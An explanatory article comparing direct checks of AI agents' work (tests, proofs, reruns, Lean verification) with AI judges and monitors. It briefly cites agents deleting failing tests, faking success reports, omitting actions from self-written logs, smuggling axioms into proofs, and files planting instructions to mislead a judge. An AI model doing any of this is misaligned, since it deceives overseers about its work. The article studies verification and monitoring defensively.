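# Checking an AI Agent's Work: Direct Verification and AI Judgement

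## What can show that an agent did its task correctly

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system in which a language model selects and carries out actions toward a goal. An agent works in many steps. It may read files, change code, query a database or fill in a web form, and it uses each result to choose what to do next. Before anyone uses the finished work, someone has to decide whether it is correct. A test, a proof checker or a repeated run can confirm that it is, or another AI can read the work and judge it correct. People who build and study agents disagree about which kind of evidence to rely on, and when.

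Suppose a shop asks an agent to add a refund rule to its software. Under the rule, a customer who returns an item within 30 days gets back the price paid, and any refund above €100 needs a manager's approval. The agent reads the existing code, writes a new function, runs the shop's tests and reports that the rule works. Its one mistake is that the function refunds the list price, so a customer who bought a €90 coat on sale for €70 will receive €90.

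A test runs the function on a sample order and compares the result with a figure set beforehand. If the sample order is a coat at full price, the function returns the expected €90 and the test passes. Including a discounted order would have exposed the mistake. The shop can also process a trial return on a copy of its database, then check that the tables show one refund of the right amount, the order closed, and the coat back in stock. This check catches faults outside the function, such as when the software sends the customer a refund notice but never records the refund. It still misses the list-price mistake if the coat was sold at full price, and it doesn't show how the agent worked.

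A monitor is an AI model that reads the full record of the agent's actions, during or after the run. It might notice that the code uses "list price" where the request has "price paid", or that the agent deleted a failing test before reporting success. It might also miss either one, since it reads the code without necessarily running it. A human reviewer brings knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as that 30 days has always meant 30 days from delivery. But a reviewer with forty other changes waiting may skim past a line that looks ordinary.

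An agent's *trajectory* is the record of its messages, its tool calls and their results. The test and the database comparison are *direct checks*, procedures whose verdict does not depend on an AI's opinion. So are a repeated run and a proof checker, which tests every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. An *AI judge* is a model asked to decide whether an agent's output or trajectory is correct, and a *monitor* is an AI judge that works from the agent's actions. The *specification* states explicitly what counts as a correct result, which here is the two clauses of the refund rule. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) points out that an instruction such as "decide whether this output is correct" is not a specification, because it directs the judge without describing what the software should do.

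### Where the right answer comes from

Each of these checks needs something to compare the refund with. Software testers call a procedure for telling correct behaviour from incorrect a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of obtaining one the *test oracle problem*. In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues note that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically while paying much less attention to recognising a correct output. Mughal and Bilal illustrate the difficulty with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it returns "false". To check that answer, a tester must already know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Unlike the leap-year rule, which is public knowledge, the refund rule exists only because the shop set it.

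When nobody can supply the exact answer for every input, testers use partial oracles. An assertion states a condition that every output must meet, such as that no refund exceeds the price paid. A metamorphic relation compares two runs. For example, returning two coats together should pay back as much as returning them separately. Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree, such as the old and new shop software on orders that the rule does not affect. The assertion would have caught the agent's mistake without anyone calculating the correct refund, but the two-coat comparison would have missed it, because the two totals match whether refunds are based on list prices or sale prices.

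A direct check can therefore rely on a poor source for what counts as correct. If the agent writes its own tests by running the new function and copying its output, those tests will expect €90 for the discounted coat and will keep passing. Mughal and Bilal call such an oracle implementation-derived. It catches later changes to the code but not a bug that was already there. In the 83 studies they reviewed of language models used to write test oracles or act as them, just over half of the oracles reached a verdict without a specification. In their account, "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is reached but gives no reason to trust it. A judge that has the written refund rule can cite it when a programmer disputes the verdict, which a judge relying on general knowledge of how shops behave can't do. Their ranking of sources is a conceptual argument about how well one can defend a verdict,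 and they did not measure which oracles err more often.

Agents make the problem harder because several different answers may be acceptable. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same request can produce different wording, tool calls and code on two runs, all of them fine, so a check has to allow legitimate variation and still catch real failures. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption of a single true oracle, since one engineer's or user's idea of correct behaviour can differ from another's. For example, a shop has to decide whether "the price paid" includes the part that a customer covered with a gift card before any test can check it. Barr and colleagues write that when no automatic oracle is adequate, the final source of the answer is a human being.

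### Outcome, process and record

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent reports from the actual outcome. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome guards against false reports, but it doesn't show how the agent got there. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists problems that can go unnoticed in that process: the wrong tool, wrong parameters, steps out of order, and irreversible side effects.

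In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary service work. They ran three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline tasks that includes refunds, and then had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside the shop's or airline's policy. A run still counted as a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, described it accurately, reported data faithfully, done what it told the customer it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes failed this stricter standard, depending on the model and domain. Mistral-Large-3's success rate in retail fell from 68% to 16%, and its errors included miscalculated refunds.

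Those figures come from an AI judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents tested. The researchers confirmed 134 of 150 randomly sampled verdicts by hand. They also read all 131 suspect successes in the airline tasks and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them. The larger reservation is that the standard treats a misdescribed policy and an unauthorised refund as equally disqualifying.

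*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a milder case. A simulated airline customer asked an agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. Both cancellations went through, the database recorded the refunds, and the agent got full marks on the benchmark. A separate tool then extracted rules from the agent's instructions and had a model check the trajectory against them. It found four messages in which the agent both wrote to the customer and called a tool. The agent had also never rechecked the reservations to confirm the cancellations. This did no harm on this run, but on another run a cancellation might fail without an error message, and an agent that didn't recheck would report success anyway.

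Whether such a slip makes the work incorrect depends on the specification. In the shop, a €150 refund without a manager's approval is wrong even if the amount is right, because the rule requires approval. Putting two things in one message would not make the refund wrong unless the shop had some reason to forbid it.

Anyone who judges the process needs a trustworthy record of it. Most logging tools collect that record from inside the agent's own software. Figuera (2026) objects in *Notarized Agents* that this makes the agent the source of truth about itself, because the faulty code that misbehaves may also write the log. Figuera proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key, giving the time, the status and a digital fingerprint of the input and output. A receipt from the shop's payment provider would be good evidence that €90 went out to the customer, but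 no evidence that the shop owed it.

A signed log can still be incomplete. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented firm that promises a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which the agent does not control, recorded four. The signature can reveal changes to entries in the log, but not an entry that was never written. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of 28 deliberately introduced omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. For the shop's approval rule, the approval system's own record is therefore much better evidence than a line in the trajectory reading "manager approved". When the surviving records cannot settle whether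 a claim is true, Zhao and colleagues give the verdict "undecidable" and note which record was missing.

### Tasks that are partly checkable

A *checkable task* is one whose important requirements a direct check can settle with acceptable effort and expense. In a *judged task*, only human or AI judgement can currently assess those requirements. The line between the two is not sharp, and most real tasks have parts of each kind. In the refund job, tests can establish whether the amounts, the 30-day limit and the approval threshold are correct. A person or an AI has to judge whether the message to the customer is clear and whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code. Some requirements need both a check and judgement. For example, a text search will find most places where the shop's software issues refunds, but someone still has to decide whether the rule belongs in each of them.

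Anthropic's guide divides the checks on a customer-service refund similarly. Direct checks establish that the ticket is resolved, that the refund went through and that the agent verified the customer's identity, while a model with a written rubric assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. In another worked example from Anthropic, one agent writes a research brief with verbatim quotations and a separate grader checks it. A plain text search can establish whether a quoted sentence appears on the cited page, but determining whether it supports the claim beside it takes reading and judgement. To assess coverage, the grader uses a seven-item checklist, which reduces the judgement needed but doesn't eliminate it.

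### How much an acceptance is worth

A check can err in two ways. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong results that it accepts, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of correct results that it rejects. The older terms "false negative" and "false positive" are used inconsistently. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) uses "false negative" for a failing test reported as a pass, while work on AI judges usually calls that mistake a "false positive". Barr and colleagues call a check, or oracle, sound if it never accepts a wrong result and complete if it never rejects a correct one. In general, no oracle can be both.

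False rejections are easy to overlook because the agent appears to have failed. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. An audit of another benchmark found that some tests looked for a script at a file path that the task did not specify.

Neither error rate answers the question that the shop will ask, which is how likely a result is to be correct once a check has accepted it. That also depends on how often the agent is right in the first place. Write *p* for the share of all results that are correct, *r* for the false rejection rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule then gives

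P(correct | accepted) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f)

If an agent produces 800 correct results and 200 wrong ones, a check that accepts 98% of correct results and 20% of wrong ones will accept 784 correct results and 40 wrong ones. About 95% of the 824 accepted results are therefore correct. It is easy to confuse the share of wrong results that pass, which is 20%, with the share of passing results that are wrong, which is about 5%.

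If an agent gets only 500 of 1,000 results right, the same check accepts 490 correct results and 100 wrong ones, so the share of accepted results that are correct drops to about 83%. The check is no worse than before, but the agent makes more errors for it to miss. This happens when a team moves an agent from routine changes to difficult ones and keeps its old tests.

False acceptances also reduce trust in the accepted results more than false rejections do. With the weaker agent, cutting false acceptances from 20% to 5% brings the share of accepted results that are correct back to about 95%. With the better agent, raising false rejections from 2% to 10% lowers that share only from 95.1% to 94.7%. False rejections mostly waste time and money, since the shop now throws away 80 correct results instead of 16.

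In practice, *f* is the hardest of the three quantities to measure, because it requires checking a sample of results with a more reliable method. It is also an average over different kinds of error. The overall rate may be 20%, but a test that contains only full-price orders will accept the list-price mistake every time, so rerunning the test won't catch it.

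## The case for direct checks

Trying to prove that the refund function pays back the right amount on every possible order would have exposed the list-price mistake, regardless of which orders the shop tested. Supporters of direct checks want a proof when someone can write one and tests otherwise. In either case, they want a procedure that other people can run themselves.

Everyone who runs such a procedure should get the same result. If the shop's accountant doubts the new function, they can run the tests themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. The agent's description of its work doesn't affect the result, however convincing it is, because the tests check only the code.

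The case for direct checks is strongest for work that people struggle to follow. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then began a project to check every step by computer, which lasted from 2003 to 2014. Human referees become less certain as a proof grows longer or uses mathematics they don't know. A proof checker needs more time for a longer proof, but it applies the same rules to every line, so the check is just as strong when an agent's proof is too hard for its reviewers to follow.

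Leonardo de Moura (2025), who created the proof checker Lean, calls the difficulty a "trust bottleneck". De Moura thinks people can build on a stranger's work with confidence once a machine has verified every step of it. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues make the fullest argument for applying this idea to software in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. They write about benchmarks, the sets of tasks developers use to compare models, but most of their argument applies to any code an agent hands over.

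### From example tests to proofs

Passing an example test, such as one sample order, shows only that the code is right on that input. Amrollahi and colleagues recall a bug in Java's standard binary search. The code found the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum, but on a very large array, the sum exceeded the largest number the variable could hold. The bug survived for nearly a decade because nobody's tests used an array that large.

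Property-based testing takes an assertion, such as the one that no refund exceeds the price paid, and has a program generate thousands of random inputs in search of one that breaks it. How much a clean run is worth depends on how rare the failing inputs are. If a share ε of the generated inputs triggers a bug, then *k* independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − ε)^k

If one order in ten is discounted, a run of 50 random orders will miss the list-price mistake about one time in 200. Amrollahi and colleagues consider a rarer bug that affects one input in 10,000. A run of 1,000 tests misses it about 90% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 30,000 tests. The formula also assumes that the generator can produce inputs that trigger the bug. If it never produces a discounted order, ε is zero and no number of tests will find the list-price mistake.

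A property usually rules out only some wrong answers. A function that never refunded anything would satisfy the shop's assertion. Differential testing against a trusted version is stricter because it checks the output for every generated input against an exact answer. For example, if the accountants already calculate refunds with a slow but reliable spreadsheet, the shop can run the same thousand orders through the spreadsheet and the new code and require equal amounts. Equal amounts show that the code reproduces the spreadsheet's results on those orders, including any mistakes. The method works well when an agent has rewritten old code to make it faster, but it is less useful when the agent is adding a rule that no earlier program applied.

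A proof covers every input. For the refund function, it would show that the refund equals the price paid for any order returned within 30 days, whatever the price or discount. Amrollahi and colleagues agree that stronger tests close many practical gaps and recommend pursuing them, but they object that any finite set of tests misses some inputs, unless there are few enough to try them all. They describe a cycle in which models master a benchmark, researchers find bugs in the passing answers, and someone adds tests that work until the next kind of bug appears. When researchers extended the tests of HumanEval, an early coding benchmark, about a third of the solutions that had passed the original tests failed.

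They also argue from the theory of computation. Alan Turing showed in 1937 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A proof checker avoids this limit because it only has to confirm that each step follows in an argument someone has supplied about one particular program, which is easier than deciding whether a program is correct. It may not accept a correct program, because nobody has found a proof, but a properly functioning checker will not accept a program that violates its specification.

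### Proofs about ordinary code

De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that proving software free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it made sense only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI now writes some of those proofs. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes work on cryptographic code already in production. Tools translate the code from Rust into Lean, specification libraries define what it should compute, and two AI systems write the proofs. Lean then checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot get a false claim accepted. But the proofs are about the Lean translation, so people who rely on the original Rust code also have to trust the translation tools.

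Amrollahi and colleagues tried the approach on bugs from widely used Python libraries. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that should list the derangements of a list, which are the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. An old version compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original one. This made no difference for lists already in order, but for the list [1, 0], the function accepted [1, 0] itself, which moves nothing. SymPy's own tests still passed. The researchers wrote the missing requirement in Lean, that any candidate the function accepts must differ from the original list at every position. They showed that the corrected code satisfies this requirement for every list and that the old code violates it on [1, 0].

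They did the same for five other bugs, and the six Lean files have a median length of 28 lines. They picked these six for clarity from about twenty attempts and wrote each specification from a report that already described the bug. Hindsight matters less for derangements, because the requirement is the definition, which a programmer could have written in advance. But testing the code against that definition on a few random unsorted lists would very probably have found the bug without a proof, so the example is better evidence for writing requirements down than for proving them.

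Amrollahi and colleagues also measured how often models could prove their own code correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote short Lean programs to given specifications. If a program passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 more to prove it wrong. On the 189 tasks of the Verina benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 142 programs that passed the tests and proved 29 of them correct. It could not prove the other 113 either correct or wrong. On the 153 tasks of VeriBench, it proved only one of its 60 passing programs correct, and GPT-5.1 did about as badly.

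Neither model proved any passing program wrong, so the experiment gives no evidence that the tests let errors through. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs were probably correct, but they object that a user who receives one has no machine-checked reason to trust it. How often users receive unproved programs depends on how well models write proofs, which changed a great deal during 2026.

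### Running the work again

A test result or a calculation also carries more weight if someone else can reproduce it. That person needs the same inputs, including a saved copy of any database or web page that the code reads and the seed, or starting value, of any random number generator. They also need the same environment, meaning the versions of the programming language, the libraries and sometimes the operating system. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that the files in a Lean project determine the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that other people can compile the code independently. Someone with no stake in the result can then rerun the test or calculation on their own machine and compare the outputs, often by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from a file that change if the file changes.

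The second person runs the finished code, not the agent. Two attempts by the agent may differ and both be correct, so comparing them would prove little. Running the same version of the code twice on the same orders should give the same amounts.

If the amounts from the two runs match, the agent did not invent its reported result, and the result did not depend on a forgotten file on the agent's machine. But the faulty refund function pays €90 for a €70 coat on any computer. Matching runs show what the code does, and someone still has to compare that with what it should do. If the amounts differ, either the record is incomplete or the program behaves differently from run to run. The mismatch alone doesn't show which run, if either, was right.

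### How a proof checker works

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, and a theorem in Lean begins with a *statement* written as code. Lean accepts a statement as meaningful even if it is false. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Xena, his project for writing mathematics in Lean. Two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes the statement. It still compiles, although no valid proof of it can exist. A statement can also be written without a proof. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics included the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, with the word "sorry" where the proof would go.

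People and AI systems usually write Lean proofs as brief instructions, such as "simplify both sides" or "argue by induction". A large program, the elaborator, expands these into a *proof term*, an expression in a minimal logical language that spells out every step. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even. The proof term contains m + n, which is half the sum, and a derivation that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). Lean treats the statement as a type, like the types for whole numbers and text in an ordinary programming language, and the proof term must be an object of that type.

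The *kernel* is the small program that decides whether the proof term is valid. Wherever the term applies a rule or an earlier theorem, the kernel checks that the inputs are what that rule or theorem requires. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how. If a bug in the elaborator produces a faulty term, the kernel should reject it.

Every proof also rests on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty. The third makes related objects equal once they are grouped together, so that 1/2 and 2/4, for example, count as the same number. An agent could add its own axiom, even one asserting the theorem it was supposed to prove, and the kernel would accept a proof that cited it. Lean therefore has a command that lists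 every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also shows when a proof is unfinished and contains "sorry".

The kernel itself can still have bugs, and AI systems helped to find several in 2026. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend exporting a proof and running several independently written checkers on it, in the hope that they will not share a bug. Breitner also used Claude to build a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that this proof assumes the consistency of set theory, and that a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still make its results wrong. To reduce the compiler risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which uses a different compiler, and proved that the translation,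 con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

The export also improves security, because an exported proof contains no code for the checker to run. Compiling a Lean project can run code in the project, since Lean is a general-purpose language, and *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code there could spoil the verification or destroy files.

### The Riemann hypothesis

One case combined all of these precautions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every point where the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge also announced a proof of the corresponding claim for a wider family, the Dirichlet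 L-functions.

Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which was too much for anyone to read. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that an attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge also admitted in the note to not yet being expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. An expert could therefore hardly judge the proof in the ordinary way, by reading it and questioning its author.

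The statement, by contrast, was short and already familiar. The map of the code in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that two short files contain all the library's claims, and the other 175,185 files contain the argument. The central statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A Mathlib contributor first added a formal version of the hypothesis years earlier "just for fun", and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's statement before any proof existed. So neither Alpöge nor Claude had a chance to shape the statement to suit their argument.

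Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of checks run at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The main ones addressed different ways in which the proof could have failed:

| Check | Problem it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | Missing or faulty code | No errors |
| List the axioms | A smuggled assumption | Only the three standard axioms |
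| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Altered definitions | Identical byte for byte |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | Steps that do not follow | No rejections |
| Run nanoda, a separate checker written in Rust, on the full export | A bug peculiar to Lean's kernel | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Run con-leche on the full export | The same, with a checker itself proved sound | Accepted in about 3 minutes 15 seconds |
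| Match the theorems against an independent copy of the statements | A proof of something else | All five match |

The con-leche time comes from HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, which drew on Sutherland's log. According to the same article, another checker, lean4lean, at first stopped on five modules because it reached a limit on computing steps. All five passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

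On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which expressed "full confidence" in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same export file. To check that the library proved Mathlib's statement rather than a lookalike, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that the statement in this file matched Alpöge's theorem. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the export. Working from the export file protected them from any malicious code in the 17 million lines. The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, although *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that Sutherland's run of that kernel on the full export was still in progress on 22 November.

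Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started from scratch at the University of Waterloo with the archive Alpöge published. All the modules compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every one, and nanoda found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the five theorems depend. Rubinstein published the scripts so others could repeat the checks.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude had also helped to write the proof. This would have been a serious weakness if they had asked Claude for its opinion of the proof, but it matters much less here because anyone who suspects Claude Code of misreporting a result can run the same checkers without it.

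Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The checkers have different authors and are written in different programming languages, so they are unlikely to share a programming error. But if Lean's logic were inconsistent, every checker that implements it faithfully would inherit the flaw. The soundness proof for con-leche addresses that possibility, provided that set theory is consistent, which mathematicians assume in nearly all their work.

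At first, relatively few people could repeat the full check. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, compiling the original took about 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines that an ordinary computer can build in one to two hours if it already has Mathlib. The shorter proof also passed nanoda, con-leche and con-ron.

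Some mathematicians were unhappy that the proof did not explain why the hypothesis is true. Supporters of direct checks think it is enough that people could confirm the proof was correct before anyone understood it.

### What a check covers

The same supporters concede that a check covers only what somebody specified. Amrollahi and colleagues write that they are not claiming that proofs eliminate specification errors, that every software task can or should have a full proof today, or that programmers should abandon tests. For example, under their derangement requirement, whatever the function accepts must be a derangement, but the function need not accept every derangement, so a function that rejected everything would satisfy it. They left out the second half on purpose because the first was enough to expose the bug.

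Mathematicians ran into the same limit in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had rechecked the proof with their own checkers and that it had passed. Mathematicians still disputed whether the theorem answered the original question, which no proof checker can settle.

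Amrollahi and colleagues want experts to review each specification before anyone relies on it. They argue that this is easier than reviewing a set of tests, because reviewers may disagree about whether a specification captures the intention but not about its literal meaning. They also admit that much of the groundwork for proofs is still missing for code that is spread over many files, keeps records between runs, or does several things at once. The shop's refund software has at least the first two of these features. The refund rule is also written as two sentences of English, so somebody has to turn it into a specification before a proof can begin, whereas the Riemann hypothesis already had a vetted formal statement.

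## The case for AI judgement

People usually give an agent an ordinary job with a few sentences of instructions and a folder of files. Supporters of AI judgement argue that most useful work starts this way, that nobody will write tests for it, and that much of it would be delivered unchecked without an AI judge.

Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, built 130 tasks of this sort with professionals in healthcare and finance. In one, an agent gets 13 files about an investment fund and writes a short memo, in its own words, on whether anything should stop the fund's first reports from going to the client. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed this error but found two smaller pricing mistakes, which came to a net $132,000, so its memo still recommended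 holding the reports back. A script that looked only for the recommendation would have accepted the memo, but an AI judge with a list of 20 criteria failed it. A better script could search for the $25.7 million overstatement, but it would also have to recognise "roughly 25.6m dollars" and every other acceptable wording, and the next request would need a different script.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, makes the same point more generally. Dedicated checking programs become hard to write and validate when correctness depends on content, presentation or the state of a particular application. The shop's refund tests are worth writing because it will rerun them after every change to its software, whereas a test for one fund memo would run only once.

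Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods rely on testers bounding the range of possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent it. This is harder with an agent that chooses its own sources and tools and remembers earlier sessions. They recommend making narrower claims about agents, some of which a program can enforce, so their review supports the criticism of tests more than the case for AI judges.

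Even where tests exist, they leave out requirements that a judge can assess. In another of Finley and colleagues' tasks, a clinician asks for a reading of the laboratory results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually temporary facial paralysis. The chart also mentions neck pain after moving furniture and slightly slurred speech, which could mean a torn artery. An agent that reads the results correctly and approves the discharge would follow the clinician's literal request but endanger the patient, so the judge's criteria require the agent to challenge the diagnosis. A judge can also find policy violations in runs that reached the correct result. GPT-5 did this for Cao and colleagues when it reread the τ-bench runs that the benchmark had counted as successes.

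### What each kind of judge sees

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the simplest kind of judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here *x* is the work, *C* is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. A judge of the final output gets the customer's or employer's request, the agent's answer and an instruction to decide whether the answer is right. It returns a verdict or a score, or a preference if the prompt contains two answers, usually with a short explanation. This takes one model call. Such a judge can't check whether the database recorded a refund in the refund job, or whether an agent that writes "all tests pass" ran the tests. It also can't look up a fact missing from both the prompt and the model's training.

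A rubric adds a list of criteria to *C*. The shop's might include "a discounted item refunds the sale price" and "the message to the customer states the amount". The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and ordinary software adds them up. The model call costs only a little more, but somebody has to write the rubric, and any requirement they forget won't affect the score. A good rubric can bring a judge's verdicts much closer to those of experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared AI judges of health advice with a panel of six medical experts, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing general principles with a structured rubric raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.79.

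A reference solution similarly helps AI judges. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) had AI judges rate the decisions that agents made when converting neuroscience data. The judges' ratings correlated weakly with a human expert's, at about 0.25. With a reference solution in the prompt, the correlation rose to about 0.50, still below the 0.61 between two human experts.

A monitor that reads the agent's trajectory can check each action as the agent takes it and raise an alarm before, for example, a refund goes out. It can also read the whole record afterwards and give separate verdicts on the outcome and the process. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a verifier that gives both verdicts. Its agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.58 for outcomes and 0.43 for process, about the same as the agreement between pairs of humans.

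A monitor needs more compute as the run gets longer, and one that reads after every step may process the earlier steps many times. Any monitor also sees only what the record contains. *Claw-Eval* (2026) therefore adds two sources that the agent does not write: the logs of the services it called, and a snapshot of the files and other state it left behind.

An agent acting as judge can go and look for what is missing. You and colleagues describe its work as a loop:

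aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(s_T)

At step *t* the judge has some information sₜ. It uses its policy π to choose an action aₜ, such as opening a file, and receives an observation oₜ. The update *u* adds the observation to this information, and after step *T* the judge gives a verdict based on everything it has gathered.

The judge used by Finley et al. works in the same container, or isolated computing environment, as the agent did. It receives the request, the names of the input files, all the criteria and a set of instructions. It can open any file, run code and read the trajectory. Its instructions are to recalculate values instead of trusting a formula, and to ignore the agent's final message when it describes what a file contains. For each criterion it returns a pass or fail with the evidence. It may spend 90 seconds per criterion, so a rubric with 50 criteria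 can take 75 minutes. The judge can check only the systems it has access to. It could confirm that the shop's database lists a refund, but not that the money reached the customer's bank. You et al. add that a judge with tools may pursue the wrong claim or misread a result, and that a file it opens may contain instructions meant to mislead it.

### A judge that runs its own checks

When such a judge runs the refund function on a discounted coat, the €90 result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. That part is a direct check, and the shop's accountant can repeat it if the judge recorded the command. The judge uses judgement when it chooses to try a discounted coat and when it decides that €90 is wrong. If it tried only full-price coats, it would miss the mistake, just as a poor test does. Claude also chose the steps of its Lean proof, but the kernel determined whether they were valid, whereas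 here the model also makes the final decision.

AI judges seem to make fewer mistakes when they explore an application before checking the agent's work in it. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge that explores an application and then generates checks for it. On a set of Android phone tasks, this judge accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 16.9% for a set of automatically generated check scripts and 15.4% for an AI judge that relied on vision alone. Part of the advantage came from declining to decide uncertain cases. The exploring judge left 18% of cases undecided and judged 95% of the rest correctly.

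### What the studies found

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. It tested three open-source coding agents, all running on GPT-4o, on 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Three human experts judged every requirement separately, disagreeing with each other on roughly 10% to 30% of them, then argued until they reached a consensus. The table gives the percentage of requirements on which each evaluator matched that consensus. Neither AI judge had the trajectory.

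| Agent under evaluation | Plain AI judge | Judge that inspects files | Average single human | Majority of three humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2 | 88.5 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3 | 83.9 | 84.9 | 94.0 |
| OpenHands | 60.4 | 90.4 | 85.7 | 94.3 |

The plain judge's score of 60% on OpenHands was a weak result, because a judge that rejected everything would have scored 57%. By the consensus, OpenHands met only about 43% of the requirements. The judge that inspected files did about as well as one expert, although the experts had an advantage because they had helped to form the consensus. Three experts voting together did clearly better than that judge.

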